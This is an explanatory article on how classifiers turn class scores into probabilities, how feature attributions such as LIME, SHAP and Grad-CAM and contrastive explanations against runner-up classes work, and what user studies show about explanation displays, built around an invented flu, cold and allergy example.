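# Showing Users the Contributing Features and the Runner-Up Classes of a Prediction

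## Class scores, explanations and how their effects are tested

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might classify an e-mail as spam or not spam, classify a loan application as likely or unlikely to be repaid, or match a patient's symptoms to a disease. Doctors, loan officers and others who use classifiers often make the final decision, so designers have looked for ways to explain predictions to them. An explanation can list the features of the input that contributed to the prediction, such as a high temperature. It can also show the other classes that came close to being chosen. Researchers have run many experiments to test whether people who see such explanations understand the classifier better, make better decisions, or only feel more confident in their decisions.

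### From class scores to probabilities

In an invented example, a classifier predicts whether a patient with fever, cough and sneezing has flu, a cold or an allergy. From these symptoms it computes a number for each class, called a class score or logit. Flu gets 3.7, cold 3.2 and allergy 0.7. Flu is the predicted class because it has the highest score, and cold is the runner-up class because it has the second-highest.

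A class score has no unit and no upper limit, and a user could do little with "3.7". Classifiers therefore commonly turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, set out for neural networks. The formula raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results:

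probability of flu = e^3.7 / (e^3.7 + e^3.2 + e^0.7) = 40.4 / (40.4 + 24.5 + 2.0) ≈ 60%

Dividing by the same sum gives cold a probability of 24.5 / 66.9, or about 37%, and allergy 2.0 / 66.9, or about 3%. The model confidence is the probability of the predicted class, here 60%.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. Adding 10 to all three scores would not change the probabilities, and flu is about 1.65 times as probable as cold because its score is half a point higher. Halving all three scores would keep flu first and cold second, but the probabilities would become 50%, 39% and 11%. A classifier can therefore rank the classes correctly and still give them the wrong probabilities.

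### When 60% means 60%

A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its predictions that are correct. In the standard example, used by Guo and colleagues, a calibrated classifier that makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, gets 80 of them right. Similarly, if it predicts a disease with 60% probability for each of 100 patients, about 60 of them should have that disease.

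That check does not test the runner-up's 37%. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, distinguish top-class calibration, which concerns only the largest probability, from full calibration, which requires the probability of every class to match how often that class occurs. Suppose that 100 patients all receive the figures 60%, 37% and 3%, and that 60 of them turn out to have flu, 20 a cold and 20 an allergy. The 60% is exactly right, but the other two figures are badly wrong. These errors do not harm someone who sees only "flu, 60%", but someone who sees all three figures will look for a cold and dismiss an allergy that is just as likely. Showing the alternatives therefore requires better calibration than showing the prediction alone.

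Calibration is also a property of groups of cases, and it is a weak one. A classifier that ignored the symptoms and gave every patient the overall rates of the three diseases would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help distinguish one patient from another.

In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of the time were overconfident on images and documents, with average confidence well above accuracy. This no longer holds for all neural networks, though people still repeat it as a general truth. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested newer image classifiers and found them underconfident on images like those they were trained on. For one of these classifiers, ConvNeXt, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.094. Temperature scaling, which divides all class scores by a single well-chosen number, cut the gap to 0.016. On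 images that differed severely from the training data, such corrections sometimes made calibration worse. On medical images, the type of network mattered more for calibration than its generation.

Berta and colleagues, who compared dozens of corrections in nearly 2,000 experiments on tables and images, still describe modern classifiers as often poorly calibrated. A correction that works on familiar cases also does not enable the classifier to recognise unfamiliar ones, and calibrated confidence "can remain confidently wrong", according to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026). In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) reviewed more than 100 papers on people who decide with AI assistance and noted that researchers seldom discussed whether the displayed confidence figures were reliable or whether users could understand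 them.

### Four displays

For the patient with fever, cough and sneezing, a designer could choose any of these:

| Display | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Prediction and model confidence | Flu, 60% |
| The same plus contributing features | Flu, 60%. Fever contributed most, then cough, then sneezing |
| The same plus alternatives | Flu, 60%. Also possible: cold, 37%; allergy, 3% |
| All of these | Flu, 60%. Fever contributed most, then cough, then sneezing. Also possible: cold, 37%; allergy, 3% |

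The contributions come from a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the score of one class. LIME and Shapley values are two well-known ways to compute these numbers. The runner-up classes are shown here only as names and probabilities. In the experiments that Lai and colleagues reviewed, most systems showed only the top prediction, and the review lists six studies in which users also saw alternatives.

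The four displays cover every combination of showing or omitting the features and the alternatives. An experiment with all four can measure what the alternatives add when the features are already on the screen, which may differ from what they add to a prediction shown alone. An experiment that compares only the first display with the last cannot separate the effect of the features from the effect of the alternatives.

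### How an experiment isolates an explanation

Suppose that users who see the contributing features diagnose 70% of patients correctly, and users who do not see them diagnose 60% correctly. We can attribute the difference to the explanation only if the two groups are otherwise alike. If users chose their own display, the more careful ones might choose the longer one and do better because of their care. Random assignment prevents this by evening out skill and care between the groups, on average. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), a study of loan decisions, the researchers randomly assigned participants to a group with a recommendation alone, with feature-based explanations, or with the predicted outcomes of the available options. They varied only the explanation, so they could attribute differences in accuracy to it.

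To measure the effect of an explanation, a study needs a comparison group that sees the same prediction without the explanation. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), one group worked without AI, a second saw a prediction, and a third saw a prediction with an explanation. Only the difference between the second and third groups measures the explanation's effect. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), Cohen, Feng and colleagues gave people visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. Unaided participants solved 24.6% of them. Four other groups saw an AI's answer, either alone or with a written rationale, a heatmap of influential image regions, or the probabilities of all the answer options. These groups solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant difference among them. A researcher who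 compared the heatmap group only with unaided participants would have attributed a gain of at least 28.9 points to the heatmap, even though participants who saw the answer alone did about as well.

The comparison group should also see the model's confidence. Otherwise, a display of alternatives adds both the 60% for flu and the existence of other candidates. The prediction-only group of Cohen and colleagues saw no probabilities, so their experiment cannot separate the value of knowing the runner-up from the value of knowing how sure the model is. Cau and Spano (2025) avoided this problem in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, a loan-approval study with 288 participants. Their comparison group saw the prediction, the model's confidence and the classifier's general accuracy, and other groups saw all this plus one style of explanation.

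Studies also need to control how many wrong predictions each group sees, since a group that sees more of them will look worse whatever its display. Cohen and colleagues chose puzzles so that every group with AI support saw six correct predictions and four incorrect ones. The predictions still came from different models in different groups, so the displays were not quite the only difference, and with 20 people in each group the study could easily have missed a modest effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), each participant judged claims with only one type of explanation or none, but everyone received both correct and incorrect advice, at high and at low certainty. This design lets researchers test whether an explanation that helps people when the advice is correct harms them when it is incorrect.

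Researchers must also choose when participants decide. If participants decide only once, with the advice in view, one who answers "flu" may have followed the classifier or may have thought of flu unaided. The judge-advisor system, a design from psychology, separates these cases by having participants decide before and after seeing the advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made a prediction and rated their confidence, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and then decided and rated their confidence again. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), the first choice reappeared already filled in, for participants to confirm or change. Researchers can then count a switch from cold to flu as influence without also counting agreement from the outset.

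A drawback of two-step designs is that the first decision may alter the second. Lai and colleagues note that such designs make people engage more deliberately with their own judgement, and a person who has committed to an answer also has a reason to defend it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology experts, their own first estimates carried slightly more weight in their final answers than the AI's advice did (0.57 against 0.41), and the weights were nearly equal under time pressure (0.50 against 0.48). The findings of a two-step experiment may not apply to a doctor who opens a file and finds "flu, 60%" already there, because she has not made a first estimate. One compromise, in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), was to have people decide alone in an earlier phase and show them the prediction and explanation only in a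 later one.

When participants see the prediction and the explanation together, even a before-and-after design measures only their joint effect. Showing the prediction first and the explanation afterwards lets researchers separate the two effects. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024), participants checked claims about confidentiality contracts and could make a first guess after seeing the prediction but before seeing the explanation. In another of their experiments, Cohen and colleagues collected three answers from participants, one before any AI support, one after the prediction and one after the explanation.

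### Understanding, decisions and confidence

In these experiments, understanding means knowing what the classifier does. Researchers can measure this directly with a simulation test, in which the user predicts the classifier's output for a new input. They judge decision quality by whether the user's final answers are correct. They also look for over-reliance, which is accepting wrong recommendations, and complementary performance, which is when the user and classifier together do better than either alone. Decision confidence is how sure users say they are of their final answer, and it is different from the model confidence shown on the screen.

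A simulation test measures how well a user predicts the classifier's outputs, which is different from how well she makes decisions about patients. She may learn that fever drives the flu score, predict every output correctly, and still be misled about a patient whose fever has another cause, unless she also knows where the classifier goes wrong. Her decisions can also improve without any understanding of the classifier. If she diagnoses half her patients correctly and the classifier diagnoses three quarters correctly, she can gain 25 percentage points by copying it blindly. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) reports a study in which people did both a proxy task and an actual decision task, and its title states the conclusion.

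People's confidence can rise without their accuracy improving. In the three-step experiment of Cohen and colleagues, with 27 participants, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after people saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Mean confidence, on a five-point scale, hardly changed with the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation. The explanation seems to have made people more confident but no more accurate. However, no participants took a third look without an explanation, so the rise in confidence might have come from going over the same puzzle again.

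In *Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022), participants predicted the output of an AI classifier. Those who received more information about it reported slightly lower confidence than the comparison group (4.75 against 4.89 on a seven-point scale) but were more often right at any given level of confidence. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) studied a system that predicts the outcomes of business processes. People became more confident in their decisions after seeing feature importance and less confident after seeing counterfactual explanations, which state how the input would have to change for another prediction. Feature importance increased the number of correct decisions only slightly, from 2.14 to 2.21 out of four.

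People's opinions of an AI are a poor guide to its effects on them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it carried an AI label, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice. Self-ratings of understanding are also a poor guide because, as Lai and colleagues point out, people can believe they understand a model better than they do.

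## What it means for a feature to contribute to a prediction

In the invented example, a feature attribution divides the flu score of 3.7 among the patient's three symptoms. The division is always relative to a baseline, which is the input the method compares the patient with. If the baseline is a patient with no symptoms and a flu score of 0, fever adds 2.0 to the score, cough adds 1.5 and sneezing adds 0.2, for a total of 3.7.

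The invented classifier is about as simple as a classifier can be. It codes each symptom as 1 if present and 0 if absent, multiplies it by a fixed weight, and adds up the results. Most classifiers do something more complicated, and attribution methods approximate it with a sum of the same form. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing methods shared this form:

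score ≈ baseline score + contribution of feature 1 + contribution of feature 2 + …

The contributions here are in points of class score, so fever's 2.0 is not a percentage or a probability. They also apply only to flu; cold has its own contributions, and a symptom that adds a lot to flu may add even more to cold. A list of contributions to flu therefore doesn't explain why flu scored higher than cold, which is what a contrastive attribution is meant to explain.

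### Choosing the baseline

A healthy patient is only one possible baseline, and the choice of baseline can change which feature ranks first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, lists others, including the average input, inputs drawn from the training data and, for images, a blurred copy.

Suppose the patient visits a fever clinic, where 90% of patients have a fever, 60% have a cough and 50% sneeze. The average flu score there is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 2.8. The patient's score is only 0.9 higher, and fever accounts for little of that difference because nearly everyone at the clinic has one.

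| | Baseline: no symptoms | Baseline: average clinic patient |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | 0 | 2.8 |
| Fever | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Cough | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Sneezing | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Flu score | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Both columns are correct. The first shows why the patient scores higher than a healthy person, and the second shows why she scores higher than the other people in the waiting room. A user who sees "cough contributed most" without the baseline cannot tell which comparison it refers to.

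### LIME

A designer can read the weights of the invented classifier directly, but a large neural network has no such list of weights for its inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method called LIME that needs only the classifier's outputs. For the flu patient it would work like this:

1. Perturb the input. LIME makes many copies of the patient's record and deletes a random selection of symptoms from each. One copy keeps fever and cough, another keeps only sneezing.
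2. Query the classifier. The first copy gets a flu score of 3.5 and the second 0.2.
3. Weight the copies by closeness. A copy that has lost one symptom counts for more than a copy that has lost all three. Ribeiro and colleagues used the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original record and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Fit a small linear model. LIME looks for the coefficients that best predict the classifier's outputs on the weighted copies, and it limits how many features the model may use. The coefficients are the explanation.

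For the invented classifier, the fit gives 2.0, 1.5 and 0.2 whatever the weights, because the scores already follow a linear formula. The original version of LIME fits the probability of a class instead of its score. Softmax makes the relation between symptoms and probability nonlinear, so a linear fit to the probability of flu would give different numbers.

LIME deletes words from text and greys out patches of similar pixels in images. The choice of pieces limits what it can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No set of patches can explain that label, because the tone is everywhere in the image. A linear model may also fit badly if the classifier behaves irregularly even close to the input. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the perturbed copies and showing it to the user.

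### Shapley values

Features often interact, which makes it unclear how to divide the credit for a prediction among them. Lundberg and Lee used a made-up sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only one of fever and cough, 2 if she has both, and 0 if she has neither. If she has both, deleting the fever raises her score from 2 to 5, which suggests that fever contributes −3. Deleting the cough gives the same result. The two contributions sum to −6, although her score is 2 points above the baseline of 0 for a patient with neither symptom.

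Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by adding the features one at a time and averaging over every possible order. Whichever of fever and cough comes first adds 5, and the other then takes away 3. Each symptom therefore averages (5 − 3) / 2 = 1, and together they account for the score of 2.

With n features, the contribution of feature i is a sum over every set S of the other features:

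contribution of i = sum over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ score(S and i) − score(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and the exclamation mark stands for the factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is what i adds at that point. For fever in the flu example, S can be empty, cough alone, sneezing alone, or both:

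1/3 × (2.0 − 0) + 1/6 × (3.5 − 1.5) + 1/6 × (2.2 − 0.2) + 1/3 × (3.7 − 1.7) = 2.0

The invented classifier has no interactions, so fever adds 2.0 every time and its average contribution is also 2.0. For any linear classifier with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its baseline value. When the baseline is 0, this is the weight times the value. Both columns of the table above follow from this rule.

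Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once. The contributions must add up to the score, a feature missing from the input must get zero, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the classifier changes so that the feature matters more. They called this use of Shapley values SHAP. Calculating the exact values takes a lot of computation, since 15 features already have 32,768 subsets, so software usually approximates them. One approximation, Kernel SHAP, uses LIME's regression but replaces the closeness weights with weights that yield Shapley values.

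Lundberg and Lee also asked 30 people to divide the credit for the sickness score between fever and cough. In this test and a similar one about sharing prize money, people's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or a third method. This is evidence that Shapley values match how people like to share credit in tiny examples they fully understand, but not that people learn how an unfamiliar classifier works from seeing these values.

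### Heatmaps

For images, designers usually show contributions as a heatmap, with bright colours over the regions that mattered. Many heatmaps start from a gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if a feature changed slightly. To get a contribution, a method has to combine the gradient with the feature's actual value. For example, the gradient of the flu score for fever is 2.0 for every patient, but fever adds nothing to the score of a patient without a fever.

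*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows which parts of a picture contributed to a class score in a convolutional neural network, a common type of image classifier. These networks produce grids called feature maps, which record where certain patterns occur in the picture. Grad-CAM takes the maps from the last convolutional layer and computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell. It averages the gradients within each map to get that map's weight, multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results, and sets negative values to zero. The resulting grid is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for one of the networks used in the paper, and software stretches it over the picture.

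A Grad-CAM heatmap, like any attribution, is computed for one class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the heatmap for "cat" covers the cat and the heatmap for "dog" covers the dog. Unlike Shapley values, the heatmap's values do not sum to the class score. The heatmap also omits evidence against the class, because Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values, reasoning that these regions probably belong to other categories. Someone unsure between two classes might want to see those regions.

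People can often recognise an object from the highlighted regions alone. In a study reported in *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants saw photographs with everything masked except the regions that an attribution method had selected. They named the object correctly 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM, 89.7% with MorphoSHAP, a newer method based on Shapley values, and 81.6% and 85.6% with two other SHAP variants. They chose MorphoSHAP as the best explanation in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM in only 15.2%, although they named more objects correctly with Grad-CAM. The task tested whether people could recognise the object, not whether they could simulate the classifier, and a person may recognise a dog from its head even if the classifier relied on the lead.

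### Correlated symptoms and absent symptoms

Suppose a clinic also records chills. Half of its patients have both fever and chills, and the other half have neither. The classifier gives fever a weight of 2.0 and chills a weight of 0. For a patient with both, how much do chills contribute to the flu score, compared with the average patient?

The answer depends on how the method fills in symptoms it has not yet added. It can draw them at random from the patient population, ignoring the symptoms already added. Fever then raises the expected score from 1.0 to 2.0, and chills contribute nothing. The method can instead account for what the added symptoms imply about the rest. Anyone with chills at this clinic has a fever, so whichever symptom is added first raises the expected score from 1.0 to 2.0, and the second adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each symptom contributes 0.5.

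Each approach has a drawback. Filling in values at random means querying the classifier about patients with fever but no chills, who do not exist at this clinic, and its outputs for them may be meaningless. Using the correlation gives credit to a symptom that the classifier ignores. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two approaches give the same result only when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by the approach that uses correlations, but suggested assuming independence to simplify the calculation. Two programs can therefore report different "SHAP values" for the same patient.

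Correlation also makes the weights somewhat arbitrary. A second classifier with a weight of 1.0 for fever and 1.0 for chills would give every patient at this clinic the same flu score as the first. Chills contributed nothing in the first classifier only because of how training happened to set the weights, so a doctor could not conclude from that classifier that chills are irrelevant to flu.

The contribution of an absent symptom depends on the baseline. Suppose a patient has a cough and sneezing but no fever, and a flu score of 1.7. If the baseline is a patient with no symptoms, fever contributes 0 and a display of the top contributors would leave it out, though a doctor might well consider the absence of fever the most important fact about this patient. If the baseline is the average patient and half of all patients have a fever, fever contributes 2.0 × (0 − 0.5) = −1.0, and the display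 can list "no fever" as evidence against flu.

Ribeiro and colleagues used this kind of display to illustrate LIME. In their example, a model predicts that an imaginary patient has flu, with sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. This is consistent with the condition that missing features get zero contribution, because that condition concerns features about which the method has no information, and a record that states "no fatigue" does contain information.

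### What a contribution does not tell the user

A feature's contribution describes how the classifier computes its score, not what causes the patient's illness. Fever raises the flu score because people with flu often have a fever, but the flu causes the fever. If the patient takes paracetamol and her temperature returns to normal, her flu score falls from 3.7 to 1.7, but she still has flu.

Some features contribute to a prediction even though they have nothing to do with the subject. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. It relied partly on the word "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism class. An attribution that gives "Posting" a large contribution is accurate about the classifier, and it lets a user discover that the classifier learned the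 wrong thing, unless the user assumes that every large contribution reflects a real cause.

An attribution can be wrong even about how the classifier itself would respond if a feature changed. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared rankings from SHAP and two other methods with the measured effects of intervening on features inside a language model. In one part of the experiment, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another (0.42 to 0.80) but corresponded poorly with the measured effects. These were internal features of the model, not inputs such as symptoms, so the result may not apply to a disease classifier. Still, it weakens the argument that a ranking must be right because several methods produce it.

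The methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey trace many such disagreements to different assumptions, such as different baselines, and argue that it usually makes little sense to ask which method is correct until someone has chosen the assumptions. That is a fair point about the mathematics, but it does not help a doctor who sees one ranking on her screen and does not know that another program would have shown a different one.

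How much a feature contributes to one prediction also differs from how important it is across all cases. If only one patient in a hundred has a fever, fever matters little to the classifier's overall accuracy, yet it may contribute the most to that patient's prediction. A feature that matters for most patients can also contribute nothing to a particular prediction.

An attribution also does not show a user how to change the prediction. For example, a user cannot work out from the contributions to the flu score alone which change would make cold the predicted class, because the same change also alters the cold score. Counterfactual explanations identify such changes directly, but they do not rank the features by importance.

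### How people misread explanations

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. The 200 participants were in the UK, and most knew little or nothing about machine learning. They saw predictions that a person had a high or low risk of a chronic disease. The models were simple enough for the explanations to be exactly accurate, so any errors came from how people read the explanations.

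Each participant saw four kinds of explanation: a bar chart of feature importance, a plot of how the prediction changes with two features, a counterfactual explanation, and the model itself. For each one, they judged whether two statements were true, false or impossible to infer. Only the first statement could be judged from the explanation. With the bar chart, for example, the first might be that glucose was the most important factor, and the second that a higher body mass index (BMI) and more insulin would raise the predicted risk. The second was impossible to infer because the bars showed how much the model relied on each feature, but not whether a higher value raised or lowered the predicted risk.

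With the plot, 85% of participants judged the first statement correctly, compared with 68% for the bar chart, 53% for the counterfactual explanation and 50% for the model itself. Participants did worse on the second statement for all four kinds. Even with the counterfactual explanation, which had the best result, only 39% recognised that they could not infer the answer. Significantly fewer did so with the bar chart, although participants found it easier to understand. Those who misread the chart were also more confident than those who recognised its limits.

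The study's design may have inflated the errors in two ways. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but participants chose it only 1.9 times on average, perhaps because it feels like giving up. Participants may also have relied on prior knowledge. Someone who has heard that a high BMI is linked to diabetes may answer "true" without misreading the chart, though this too confuses a fact about the world with a fact about the model.

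The bar chart showed importance across all cases and had no plus or minus signs, so the study did not directly test attributions for single predictions. Xuan and colleagues cite an earlier study by Chromik and colleagues that examined such attributions. Its participants made the opposite mistake, treating an explanation of one prediction as information about the whole model.

### Changing the content or the format

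Better displays might prevent some of these errors. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tested explanations of QCancer, a regression-based tool that estimates a patient's cancer risk. They ran the experiment with 99 members of the public and 69 medical students in the UK, using invented patients who might have stomach or gullet cancer.

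One study compared SHAP with a simpler method, Occlusion-1, which resets one feature at a time to its baseline value and measures how much the predicted risk changes. The baseline was a healthy 40-year-old non-smoker of the same sex as the patient, with a BMI of 25. Each participant saw SHAP contributions as a chart and Occlusion-1 contributions as either a chart or a list of sentences, for both a high-risk and a low-risk patient.

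One of the patients was a 65-year-old heavy smoker with a predicted risk of 31.9%. According to the sentences, difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.8 percentage points, her age by 28.7, indigestion by 22.1, smoking by 17.7 and loss of appetite by 11.3, while her BMI of 30.6 lowered it by 2.2. Each sentence is easy to understand, but the figures sum to 108 points, more than three times her predicted risk, because Occlusion-1 does not divide the prediction among the features as Shapley values do. The list would also make poor advice, since the patient cannot get younger and should not gain weight to lower her predicted risk.

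The format affected whether people could find the most important feature. For low-risk patients, 45.5% of answers from the public were correct with the SHAP chart, 57.4% with the Occlusion-1 chart and 90.3% with the sentences. For high-risk patients, between 80% and 89% were correct with each format. Part of the gap probably arose because the low-risk charts all used the same scale, which made the SHAP bars especially short and hard to compare.

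Participants also rated how well they understood each explanation, from 0 to 10. The public gave the sentences 6.57, the SHAP chart 5.67 and the Occlusion-1 chart 5.62. Since the two charts scored almost the same, the simpler method, Occlusion-1, seems to have improved the public's understanding only when presented as text. Medical students gave the sentences 6.73 and the SHAP chart 6.18, also a significant difference. They gave the Occlusion-1 chart 6.81, which was not significantly higher than the SHAP chart's score. The results for trust were less consistent. Compared with the SHAP chart, the public trusted the sentences more, while the students trusted the Occlusion-1 chart more.

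People understood much less than these ratings suggest. When participants had to pick the correct meaning of a feature's percentage from four descriptions, only the medical students given Occlusion-1 reliably did better than guessing. The methods did not differ significantly in either group, and Rago and colleagues suspect the question was too hard to reveal a difference. Even so, many people who could name the top feature did not know what its percentage meant.

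The experiment did not include a SHAP explanation written in sentences, because Rago and colleagues saw no fair way to put an average over many combinations of features into plain words. It therefore cannot fully separate the effect of the explanation method from that of the format. It also had no group that saw only the predicted risk, so it cannot show whether any of the explanations was better than none.

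## Which alternative outcome to show and how to explain the difference

For the patient with fever, cough and sneezing, an explanation can include an alternative outcome to flu, but researchers use "alternative outcome" to mean several different things.

One alternative outcome is the runner-up class, here cold, which depends only on the class scores and is the same for every user. Another is the foil, the outcome the user has in mind as the alternative when she asks "why flu?". A doctor who sees this patient in pollen season may have expected allergy, and explaining why flu scored higher than cold would not answer her question. A counterfactual explanation instead shows how changing the patient's features would change the prediction. Without the fever, the flu score falls to 1.7 and the cold score to 2.7, so the classifier would predict a cold.

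Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, also distinguish contrastive explanations from counterfactual ones. A contrastive explanation shows the user why the model chose one outcome instead of another for the unchanged input. For images, *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) describes heatmaps that address "Why P, rather than Q?" without changing the picture.

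*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the term differently. Its logic-based definition of a contrastive explanation is a set of features whose change allows the prediction to change, which is close to what most researchers call a counterfactual explanation. Under this definition, fever alone is the contrastive explanation for a flu prediction. The model predicts flu for every patient with a fever, whatever their other symptoms, so cough and sneezing count as irrelevant, although a feature attribution still gives each of them a score.

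### Choosing the rival class

*Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists the alternatives that earlier methods used: all other classes together, any other class, the class with the second-highest probability, a class the user picks, or the prediction of a smaller model. The second-highest class is easy to select but can be a poor choice.

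Xie and colleagues use a photograph of several instruments as an example. The classifier gives cello 84%, acoustic guitar 8%, banjo 4%, violin 2% and electric guitar 1%. The runner-up, acoustic guitar, refers to a different object, on the left of the picture. For the object on the right, the main alternative to cello is violin, in fourth place. Xie and colleagues therefore group the top classes into clusters that often appear together among a classifier's top predictions. They first contrast the clusters and then the classes within each cluster. The heatmap contrasting cello with violin highlights the large bottom of the instrument.

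This problem does not arise for the flu patient, because the three diseases are alternative explanations for the same symptoms, but it could arise for a patient with two illnesses at once.

### Subtracting one attribution from another

A contrastive attribution explains the difference between two class scores. To derive it, write each score as a baseline score plus the contributions of the features, and subtract one line from the other:

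flu score − cold score = difference in baseline scores + (fever's contribution to flu − fever's contribution to cold) + the same for cough + the same for sneezing

With a patient without symptoms as the baseline, every baseline score in the example is 0, and the full set of contributions looks like this:

| | Flu | Cold | Allergy | Flu over cold | Flu over allergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | +1.5 | +3.0 |
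| Cough | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0 | +1.3 |
| Sneezing | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| Total | 3.7 | 3.2 | 0.7 | +0.5 | +3.0 |

Cough is the second-largest contributor to the flu score, but it adds exactly as much to the cold score, so it doesn't distinguish the two. Sneezing adds a little to flu but more to cold, so it counts against flu in this comparison. Cough would matter if the doctor had allergy in mind instead, so a symptom's importance depends on the foil.

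Unlike a contribution to a single score, a contribution to the difference between two scores corresponds directly to a change in the odds between the two classes. Fever multiplies the odds of flu against cold by e^1.5 ≈ 4.5, cough does not change them, and sneezing multiplies them by e^−1.0 ≈ 0.37. Together, the three make flu 1.65 times as probable as cold.

Subtracting one class's attributions from the other's is exact for Shapley values and plain gradients if both attributions use the same baseline. It can go wrong with LIME, which may select different features for the two classes, and with Grad-CAM, which discards negative values before the subtraction. Applying the attribution method directly to the difference between the two class scores is safer.

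Contrastive attribution involves two easily confused comparisons, one with another class for the same patient (the foil) and one with another patient (the baseline). If the baseline is the average visitor to the fever clinic, fever adds only 0.15 to flu's lead over cold and sneezing subtracts 0.5. The total is −0.35 because the average visitor has a larger flu lead, 0.85. So fever best explains why this patient has flu and not a cold, but sneezing best explains why flu's lead is smaller than usual. *Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) uses the word "contrast" for the comparison with a baseline. Its method for text classifiers uses reference texts that score almost nothing for the class as the baseline, and subtracts the network's internal responses to them rather than subtracting class scores.

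*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) gives a reason for contrast that does not depend on what users want: an attribution for one score can change while the classifier's behaviour stays the same. If someone adds 2.0 to the weight of sneezing for all three diseases, every sneezing patient's scores rise by the same amount, so no prediction or probability changes. Yet sneezing now contributes 2.2 to the flu score and overtakes fever as the top contributor. Its contribution to flu over cold is still −1.0.

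This is a strong argument against using single-score attributions to explain why one class won. However, subtraction also loses information, because a contribution of 0 can mean either that a feature is irrelevant to both classes or, as with cough, that it strongly supports both. A doctor who saw only "flu over cold" might conclude that the classifier had not used the cough.

### Foils among thousands of words

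The choice of foil matters even more for language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from tens of thousands of candidates. Yin and Neubig gave GPT-2 the words "Can you stop the dog from", and it continued with "barking". An ordinary attribution usually ranks the word just before the prediction, here "from", as the most important. That word explains why a verb ending in "-ing" follows, but not why the verb is "barking". When the foil is "crying", the most important word is "dog", and when it is "walking", the most important word is "stop".

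One study adapted three attribution methods by subtracting the output for the foil (the alternative word) from the output for the target. It checked the results against 12 kinds of sentence in which a grammatical rule identifies the relevant word, such as a plural noun that requires "themselves" instead of "herself". The contrastive versions generally ranked the relevant word higher than the ordinary versions did, and the ordinary versions did not always beat random numbers.

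A good foil can be hard to find outside such sentences. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model failures on standard benchmarks by attributing the score difference between a wrong token and a correct one. It included only failures where replacing the wrong token put the model back on course and the two scores differed by more than 1. Only 17% of failures on a benchmark of long multi-step tasks met these conditions, and 41% on a mathematics benchmark. Even then, the attributions were informative only in some cases. Designers of a three-class disease classifier don't have to search for a foil, but they still have to decide which of the two other classes to show.

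### Two attributions side by side

A display could show the flu contributions next to the cold contributions. This would keep all the information, since the user could do the subtraction herself and would also see that cough supports both diseases. But she would have to compare each pair of numbers, and the format can easily mislead her.

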